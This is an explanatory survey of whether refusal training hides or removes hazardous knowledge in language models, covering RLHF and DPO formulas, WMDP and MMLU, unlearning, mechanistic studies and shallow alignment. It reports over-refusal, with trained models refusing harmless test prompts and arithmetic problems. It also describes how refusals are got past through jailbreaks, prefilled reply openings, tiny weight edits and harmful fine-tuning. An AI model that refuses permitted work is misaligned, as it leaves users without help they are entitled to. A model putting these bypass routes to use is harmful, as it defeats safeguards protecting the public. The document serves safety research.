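# Refusal and dangerous capability in language models: changing what a model says versus changing what it knows

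## The difference between refusing and not knowing

A large language model is a program that continues text. By training on an enormous amount of writing, it learns to reproduce and recombine much of what that writing contained, including some facts and methods that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have two broad ways to keep a model from sharing this material. They can train it to refuse, which means declining a request whether or not it could answer, or they can try to damage the knowledge so that the model can't give a useful answer. The results can look identical to a user.

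Suppose two models refuse every question about a dangerous family of viruses. One was trained on the scientific literature about those viruses and then trained to refuse. The other was also trained to refuse, but its training data never included that literature. A user who asks ordinary questions gets the same polite refusal from both, so telling them apart requires some other observation.

A correct, detailed answer to an oddly phrased question shows that a model has the knowledge, but a thousand failed phrasings don't show that it lacks it, because the next one might work. Here, a model has a *capability* if it can do or state something when used in some way, whatever it does by default. A model that refuses to share what it knows therefore has the capability and an ignorant one doesn't, but ordinary conversation doesn't reveal the difference. Better evidence comes from looking beyond the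 model's text, which requires a rough understanding of how a model works.

### How a model comes to know things, and to refuse

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, it computes a score *z* (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

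The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces both long technical answers and refusals.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they show the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Knowing some virology helps a model predict virology papers, so these adjustments teach it virology even though nobody instructs it to learn the subject. The resulting base model has no settled habit of declining anything. Developers then fine-tune it by training the same parameters further on a much smaller, chosen set of material. The model mostly learns to refuse at this later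 stage, when it already has the knowledge, and it can learn to refuse without losing that knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes safety training as leaving capabilities in the model and teaching it to use them selectively, depending on how legitimate a request looks.

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers to produce its final scores. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. To find this direction, they can average a layer's activations over texts that involve the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. Call the difference *d*. For a new activation *h*, the dot product *h*·*d* roughly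 measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of *d* to *h* pushes the model's processing towards the concept. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built directions of this kind for an early version of their method. They recorded the activations for a prompt calling the model a novice in some field and subtracted those for a prompt calling it an expert. The result was meant to point towards an absence of knowledge. However, a direction only summarises average activations, so finding one for a topic does not locate the facts about that topic.

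With these tools, a researcher can look for differences between a model that refuses and one that doesn't know in at least three places. The first is the probabilities they give to possible answers. Forced to choose among four candidates, the model that knows the answer may give it the highest probability, even if it would have refused when answering freely. The second is the activations. A researcher can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the right answer from a layer's activations, and then test it on new questions. Li and colleagues ran this check on models they had tried to make forget, because such a model "may still retain hazardous knowledge, but refuse to answer". The third is the response to further training. Suppressed knowledge tends to return after a little fine-tuning, an effect known as relearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez,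 Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies in which a few examples were enough. A model that never had the knowledge also learns from the examples, so the signs of suppressed knowledge are faster learning or the return of facts that the examples did not contain.

### What an intervention scores, and what it removes

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on a formula called the objective. An *output-level intervention* uses an objective that scores only the text a model produces. The standard methods for teaching refusal, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), work this way. A *representation-level intervention* uses an objective that acts on the model's activations. One example is RMU, which Li and colleagues propose for removing hazardous knowledge.

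An output-level objective might train a model to make a refusal more probable than a helpful answer to the same request, without specifying how the model arrives at those probabilities. A representation-level objective applies to the model's internal activations rather than to what it writes. It might move one layer's activations on a set of virology papers far from their original values while keeping its activations on encyclopedia articles in place. To keep them in place, it penalizes the squared distance between the new and old activations, ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖², for each harmless text.

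Whether training removes knowledge or only hides it doesn't depend simply on whether the objective scores the model's outputs or its internal representations. A model can satisfy an objective on its activations by learning to recognise the topic and scramble its own processing whenever the topic comes up. The facts could then remain in the parameters and be usable again once someone undoes the scrambling. An output-level objective, meanwhile, can aim to remove knowledge rather than train refusal. Barez and colleagues describe gradient ascent, an old and blunt technique that does this by training the model to assign lower probability to a body of hazardous text. With either kind of objective, only experiments on the resulting model can establish whether the knowledge survives.

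The same caution applies to the word *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set of texts containing the knowledge to keep. Barez and colleagues go beyond behaviour and ask that the model no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge. A developer can test whether the model exhibits the knowledge, but determining whether it retains the knowledge raises the same problem as the two models discussed earlier. Wybitul judges that many existing methods mask the knowledge they are said to remove. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use a weaker verb, writing that unlearning algorithms "suppress" capabilities and that making the suppression robust has been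 persistently difficult.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether refusal can be decoupled from capability may have any of three things in mind.

If a model can stop refusing without losing its capability, refusal training protects the public only until an attacker removes it. Researchers can test this by removing the refusals with any method and comparing the model's scores on knowledge tests before and after.

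A developer wants to know whether a dangerous capability can be removed from a model, so that safety no longer depends on refusal. Li and colleagues hope that removal would protect against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get around a refusal, because a jailbroken model that lacks the knowledge has little to offer an attacker. Barez and colleagues object that a model may rebuild what it lost by combining harmless knowledge that it kept, though they support this more by argument than by measurement. If they are right, deleting facts should accomplish less as models become better at reasoning, because a stronger reasoner needs fewer facts to work out the rest.

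A virologist wants to know whether a model can lose the hazardous capability and keep the legitimate one. Much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to evade immunity. A model that refuses can take context into account, although the context is usually whatever the user chose to type, whereas removing the knowledge removes it for every user. Li and colleagues deliberately accept some of this loss. They divide knowledge into the hazard itself, expert-level material close to it, and general background, and they aim to remove the expert-level material, which includes expert virology, so that the hazard goes with it. They also built a test for chemistry but did not attempt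 unlearning there, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Removal on its own is trivial, since overwriting every parameter with random numbers eliminates the hazard but also destroys the model. It becomes interesting only when combined with the virologist's demand. Refusal might also be easy to remove from a model whose knowledge is very hard to remove, which is the worst combination for a developer.

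### Hosted models and open weights

How much the difference between refusing and not knowing matters depends on who holds the model's parameters. A hosted model stays on the company's computers, and users only exchange text with it. The company can filter what goes in and what comes out, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, and quickly replace the model. Refusal is therefore one of several safeguards. These safeguards can fail. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems, though they also report that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs.

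An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The downloader can leave out any filter, because it is separate software, and nobody monitors the conversations. The developer cannot recall the copies. Any protection therefore has to be in the parameters and survive a person who is free to edit them, so whether an attacker can undo it is almost all that matters. Removing safeguards is common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on that platform in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The tags are only labels, so the count indicates how widespread the practice is but not how capable each model remained. The models people start from are strong, however. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

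Removing knowledge from a model also has to meet a higher standard when the weights are open. Li and colleagues point out that a company that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service. Knowledge that is only hidden may then do little harm, because outsiders can't retrain the model to recover it and then use the result. With open weights anyone can do that, and Li and colleagues say their approach does not address relearning in that case. The same method could therefore be adequate behind a company's service and close to useless in a public release. This is part of the appeal of keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining text, which Casper and colleagues regard as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

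### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on these questions measure how much a model knows, usually with a pair of multiple-choice tests.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, tests hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The test is called a proxy because it covers precursors, neighbours and components of real weapons knowledge, which would be hazardous to test publicly. Li and colleagues also removed anything their experts flagged as sensitive.

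*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests general knowledge. It has 15,908 questions, also with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. The best model in the original paper, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 43.9% with a few worked examples in its prompt. Leading models now score over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the test no longer separates the best from one another, but it can still show whether unlearning has damaged a model's general knowledge. An unlearning method is usually considered successful if the WMDP score falls towards 25% and the MMLU score doesn't change.

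Both tests can help tell the two models apart because researchers compare the scores a model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer. The model doesn't write a reply, so it can't refuse. A model that only learned to decline should still do well on WMDP, while one that never learned the material should score near chance. Results on these questions can differ widely from how well a model converses. One of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues ran for comparison cut a small open model's score on a test of conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, but the model still got about 60% of the biosecurity questions right.

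Someone guessing at random on all 3,668 questions would score within about 1.4 percentage points of 25% about 95% of the time, so an overall score of 30% is low but very unlikely to come from pure guessing.

A high score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge does not make a model dangerous. Li and colleagues note that the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar gap in GPT-3, which could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and still get a calculation wrong by not following it. Picking the right answer from four options is also easier than producing it unprompted or recognizing why a laboratory procedure has failed.

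Low scores are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, which is reasonable if nobody has tampered with the model. After unlearning, the score could also be low because the training disrupted how the model handles such questions but left the facts intact. Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 sensitive biosecurity questions that they had held back, and found that accuracy on the public and private sets was similar both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. It doesn't show whether the knowledge behind either set is gone, because the private questions use the same format and would miss hidden knowledge in the same way.

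An overall MMLU score can also hide the loss of a whole subject, such as virology, because it is an average. If the 57 subjects count equally and accuracy in one falls from 75% to 25%, the overall score drops by less than one point.

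## What RLHF and DPO change in a model

RLHF and DPO, the standard methods for teaching refusal, both train a model on comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes replies of that kind more probable. When the request is dangerous, the better reply is usually a refusal. The formulas for the two methods partly show what happens to the knowledge behind the answer that the model no longer gives.

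### The RLHF objective

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe what the developer does next. From a set of comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each reply *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The fit assumes that people prefer reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*u*)) turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

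E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply *y*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step. E is an average over training requests and over replies that the model in training writes to them. The KL divergence is the average of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*) over the same replies. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Without this penalty the model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In practice the reward is usually given once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to each token.

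This problem has an exact solution:

π_best(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore a reweighted version of the reference model. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. That factor can be tiny but it can't be zero, so the ideal trained model can still produce every reply that the reference model could produce. Suppose β is 0.1 and a refusal scores 2 points more than a hazardous answer. The odds of the hazardous answer relative to the refusal then fall by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. No user is likely to see that answer by asking the same question again and again, yet it has only become rarer. Real training reaches this solution only approximately, so the formula describes the target and not any particular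 model.

### The DPO loss, with numbers

DPO skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

The last term is the same for any two replies to one request, so it cancels when they are compared. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs consisting of a preferred reply *y*_w and a rejected reply *y*_l:

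loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − log(π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)) ] )

Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for a pair consisting of a refusal and a hazardous answer is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the hazardous answer by 15, the bracket equals 5 − (−15) = 20. With β = 0.1, the loss drops to −log σ(0.1 × 20) = −log σ(2) = 0.127.

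The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the hazardous answer is 300 tokens long, many different changes can produce the same fall of 15, and therefore the same loss of 0.127. Every token could become about 5% less likely. Alternatively, the first token could become some 3 million times less likely while every later token stayed as likely as before, given the tokens before it. The model would then almost never begin the answer, but would complete it as fluently as ever if something else supplied the beginning. A third possibility is that five tokens stating the crucial facts each become about 20 times less likely, which is roughly what forgetting would look like.

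The training signal also weakens once the model prefers the refusal. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight on each pair's gradient is proportional to how wrongly the model currently ranks the two replies. In the example, that weight falls from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.12, about a quarter of its original value.

Neither formula contains a term for what the model knows. Both depend on the parameters only through the probabilities of whole replies, so a developer who wanted to remove knowledge would have to hope that removing it was the easiest way to change those probabilities. The drift penalty makes this less likely. If the training requests include ordinary questions about virology, a model that lost its knowledge of virology would answer them differently and incur a larger penalty. Rafailov and colleagues present keeping the knowledge as a virtue. They want a coding assistant to understand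 common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, and a chatbot to be aware of a popular misconception without repeating it as true.

### What researchers found inside the trained models

The loss permits training to hide a capability without removing it, but this doesn't prove that training does so. Researchers have investigated the question by comparing models before and after training. The early work used a small model and an easy target.

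Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, less toxic. Each layer of the model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the incoming activation and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response. The researchers found neurons whose vectors push the model towards insults and obscenities. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed. Every set of parameters they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Many small changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee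 and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability and left it in place. To check this, they made a very small edit to the trained model, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

Part of this explanation did not hold up. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took each model before DPO and gave its toxic neurons the activations they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement, depending on the model, so silencing a few toxic neurons explains only a minor part of DPO's effect, especially in the newer models. The rest came from slight shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons, a little over half of which moved away from toxicity while the others moved towards it. But Yang and colleagues also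 found that the neurons' vectors had barely changed, and they too think that the training only masks what the model learned earlier. In their view, the changes are slight everywhere, so a small disturbance in many different places might undo the masking.

Neither study examines the kind of knowledge that matters for weapons. Swearing is a habit and requires no facts. The similarity of the parameters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tiny changes transformed the model's behaviour and could presumably damage a fact as well. Knowing which inputs the changes act on is more helpful.

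Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this in a small model trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with an object, because neither is dangerous alone: one can design a bicycle or read the history of bombs. They fine-tuned the model to return an empty answer to the unsafe combinations, using imitation, DPO, or an output-level form of unlearning. An MLP layer multiplies its input *a* by a matrix of parameters *W*. Fine-tuning adds a change Δ*W*, so the layer now computes

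(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + Δ*Wa*

The added term was close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that *W* itself rarely produces. So the layer still performs its old computation on an unsafe input, then adds a signal that later layers can use to produce a refusal. Experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models gave similar results.

The same analysis explains why jailbreaks work. In the artificial setting, successful jailbreaks produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs, so the added term stayed small and the model carried out the request. Jailbreaks succeeded against the DPO-trained model 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on their type. The model could not have completed those requests correctly if training had destroyed its ability to perform the task.

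Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of factual knowledge before and after post-training, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They asked base models and their fine-tuned versions to judge simple statements, such as that Paris or Seattle is in France. They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false one, replaced a single activation with the corresponding saved one, and checked whether the verdict moved from false towards true. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the model uses the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after full post-training had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The maps average over many statements, so they could miss the loss of a few individual facts.

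Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but activations from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. This suggests that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones beside them. A simple classifier trained on the base model's activations to tell true statements from false ones worked about as well on the fine-tuned model as one trained on that model itself, but the refusal direction changed a great deal. The facts tested were harmless ones about cities, numbers and vocabulary. Training did not push the model to suppress them, and hazardous facts may fare differently. Still, together with Jain and colleagues' result, these findings make wholesale forgetting an unlikely explanation for refusal.

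### Three training methods on three models

If the knowledge mostly survives, the choice of training method still matters because it affects how hard it is to get past the refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) with three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate good replies, including refusals. The second is SFT on replies that begin by reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), learns from preference pairs as DPO does but without a reference model, so nothing in its loss directly penalises drift.

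They tested the results on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which are harmful requests, some plain and some disguised in one of six ways, and on 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak, which are more elaborate. An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier judged the reply harmful. They measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, on 250 XSTest prompts.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
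|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (base model) | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | none (base model) | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
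| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did worst almost everywhere. It allowed the most StrongREJECT attacks to succeed on every model and also refused the most harmless requests, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain its failures. ORPO was the hardest to attack, but it refused about a third of the harmless requests on all three models. Adding reasoning to SFT helped a lot on StrongREJECT and much less on WildJailbreak. Against the Llama model trained this way, 6.7% of StrongREJECT attacks and 45.3% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test set.

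Some of ORPO's advantage over SFT may come from its training data. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while both kinds of SFT used 20,000, most of them benign. The over-refusal counts are also imprecise because they rely on stock phrases such as apologies. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the ORPO version of Gemma twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

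The training examples may explain the high over-refusal rates. Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless wording, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models learn to refuse in response to that wording too. They rewrote harmful training prompts to remove only the harmful part, then tested a Llama 3 model on them before and after it was trained to refuse the originals. It refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before the training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Even with some 22,000 ordinary instructions mixed in, a model in their experiments refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic problems, though it had presumably not lost the ability to solve them. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with just 248 harmless prompts closely matched to the harmful ones, refusals of arithmetic fell to 1%, but the success rate of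 attacks on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%.

### The claim of a three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to study how each model produces its refusals. The results depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama after plain SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly after both methods, and in Qwen, MLP blocks dominated regardless of method.

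From this they derive three properties that a safe model should have. Refusal should be distributed, so that it doesn't depend on a few fragile components. It should be separable from capability, so that pushing the model's activations towards refusal leaves its general abilities intact. It should also be correctable by small, local edits. No method they tried produced all three. In Llama after plain SFT, for example, a strong push towards refusal cut the score on a 200-question sample of MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 35.5% to zero. The same push hardly changed Gemma's scores. Edits to single attention heads did not usefully correct either model.

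Lost knowledge alone can't explain the score of zero, because guessing would have scored 25%. The model must have stopped giving usable answers. This test of separability therefore shows whether one can adjust refusal without breaking the model's ability to respond. It doesn't show whether one can remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest.

The claim summarizes results from nine trained models and does not show that the three properties are incompatible. Nguyen and colleagues also shift their criteria slightly. They define separability by how a push towards refusal affects capability, and the ORPO version of Gemma does well on that measure, with MMLU scores that stay between 44% and 47%. But they count ORPO as failing on separability because it refuses too many harmless requests. A broader adjustment to several layers of the same model partly corrected this, though not in the fine-grained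 way they ask for. It reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the success rate of attacks stayed at about 5% or below.

The methods the study left out matter more. It excluded online preference training, which includes standard RLHF, because the model keeps writing new replies and learning from their scores, and the changing data would have spoiled the comparison. It also did not test DPO, and it left the combination of reasoning and preferences for future work. All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters. The results are a good reason not to assume that any refusal training is enough, but they provide little evidence about large commercial models, which may have been trained with several of the omitted methods.

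### Can refusal be robust if the knowledge stays?

Knowledge left in the parameters does harm only if someone can extract it. One could therefore argue that, despite the evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place, this needn't matter if the change in behaviour is robust enough. The formulas allow for this, since a reward gap of 2 made the hazardous answer 485 million times less likely relative to the refusal, and a larger gap or a smaller β would make it even less likely.

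Some experimental evidence supports this too. None of the 420 StrongREJECT attacks succeeded against the ORPO version of Gemma, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7%, and only 3.4% of the WildJailbreak attacks did. The model still answered nearly half of the MMLU questions correctly, so general ignorance does not explain its safety. However, Nguyen and colleagues give no MMLU score for the model before ORPO training and did not test hazardous knowledge, so their results can't show how much general or hazardous knowledge it kept. Jain and colleagues found that DPO was harder to defeat than plain imitation. When they took a model trained by imitation and pushed its parameters further in the direction that safety training had already moved them, it resisted more jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs.

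The weakness of this reply is that the factor of 485 million applies only to requests that the training reached, and a jailbreak is an attempt to find one that it didn't. In Jain and colleagues' successful jailbreaks, the added parameters did almost nothing, so the model computed nearly what it would have without them. That helps an attacker only if the model still has a capability the attacker wants. A developer can keep finding such inputs and training on them, but can't know when they have all been found.

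The developer of a hosted model can patch each gap after it comes to light, so a refusal that fails once in several hundred serious attempts may still protect well enough against many kinds of harm, though perhaps not the worst. It protects much less once the weights are open. Lee and colleagues undid their own training with a tiny edit to the model and no further training. Their model was old and the training concerned bad language, but the result still illustrates a general lesson. A model's resistance to prompts is very weak evidence that its refusals will survive someone who can change the model.

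## How far into an answer refusal training reaches

In the DPO example, training could reach the same loss by making every token of a hazardous answer slightly less likely or by making only its first token millions of times less likely. Real refusal training seems closer to the second case. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training *shallow* when it changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained this way rarely starts a harmful answer, but if the answer has already been started, the model would continue it much as it would have before the training.

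### Comparing two models token by token

Per-token KL divergence shows where in a reply the training has changed a model. A researcher takes a fixed text, runs both the trained model and its untrained base version over it, and compares their probabilities for the next token at each position *k*:

KL at position *k* = Σ *p*(*v*) · log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Here *p*(*v*) is the trained model's probability for that token, given the request and the text so far, and *q*(*v*) is the base model's. The drift penalty in RLHF adds the sums from every position in a reply, then averages the totals over replies that the model in training writes.

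Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, the first of which opens a refusal. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.96, 0.01 and 0.03, while the base model gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The KL divergence is 0.96·log(9.6) + 0.01·log(0.025) + 0.03·log(0.06), or about 2.05. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model might give 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 where the base model gives 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The divergence there is about 0.001, so training has hardly changed the model's predictions at that position.

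Qi and colleagues compared the refusal-trained and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. The two versions' next-token predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

In the same work, the trained models almost always refused with a stock phrase: Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers also had the base models, which had no refusal training, continue replies that began with a refusal. Without this opening, the base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%, and for Gemma it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught these models how to continue a refusal, so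 refusal training needed to add little more than the opening words. When a reply opened differently, the trained models' safety fell quickly.

The opening tokens also matter when a model is fine-tuned later. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could apply such a penalty whenever customers fine-tune its models. The penalty doesn't protect models with open weights, because whoever downloads the model chooses the training objective.

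### Why training takes the shortcut

Qi and colleagues attribute the short reach of refusal training to the data that models learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write next. The penalty for drifting from the base model probably adds to this, because it applies when the model changes the opening but not when it continues the refusal as the base model would.

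This account explains why training never covers the middle of a harmful answer, but not why training on the later tokens of refusals has so little effect. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) address that in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* with a property they call *autoregressive consistency*, a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, each text has a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

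A model learns little from a token that it already expects. When training raises the log-probability of a token with current probability *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.95 if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 if the preceding words give a word in the middle a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that when later tokens are this predictable, their positions contribute little to the first training step under SFT and DPO. Their probabilities therefore stay close to the base model's, so they contribute little to the next step too.

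An earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), also attributed shallow alignment to stronger training signals at early tokens. It reasoned that early tokens influence every prediction that follows, which means the problem should affect any text. Lyu and colleagues instead argue that the problem depends on how predictable the text is. If they are right, a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer should teach the model a lot, because nothing before the refusal makes it likely.

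The proof describes an idealised case. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They reasonably call this high for ordinary prose, where the same thing can be said in many ways. But at a probability of 0.5, the training push on a token is still 0.5, and a reply has many more late tokens than early ones. The theorem also assumes a limit on the total size of the training steps. Autoregressive consistency probably explains why training favours the opening, but it doesn't imply that later tokens must stay unchanged.

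### Training that reaches further

Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, and mixed these with ordinary instructions. After this training, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. The success rate of attacks on the opening of a reply fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, and that of an automated search for inputs that defeat refusals fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model lost little general usefulness, with judges preferring its replies to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

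Recovery training of this kind has a limited reach. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time when 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Lyu and colleagues call depth an incomplete goal because a disturbance later in the reply could turn a chat model to a harmful answer even after it had begun to refuse. This happened in more than 75% of their tests. Training Llama 2 on recoveries near the start of a reply cut this rate to 18–34%, and training it on recoveries from anywhere in the reply cut it to 3–6%. The second version was also nearly as good as the first against disturbances at the start of a reply.

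DPO can also reach much further than the theory suggests. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had already been removed. They sorted the preference pairs by difficulty and trained in three stages, from easy to hard. At the end of each stage, the current model became the new reference model. To see how deep the effect went, they ran the models over unsafe replies and computed the suppression at each token:

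δ(*t*) = log π_before(*y*_t | *x*, earlier tokens) − log π_after(*y*_t | *x*, earlier tokens)

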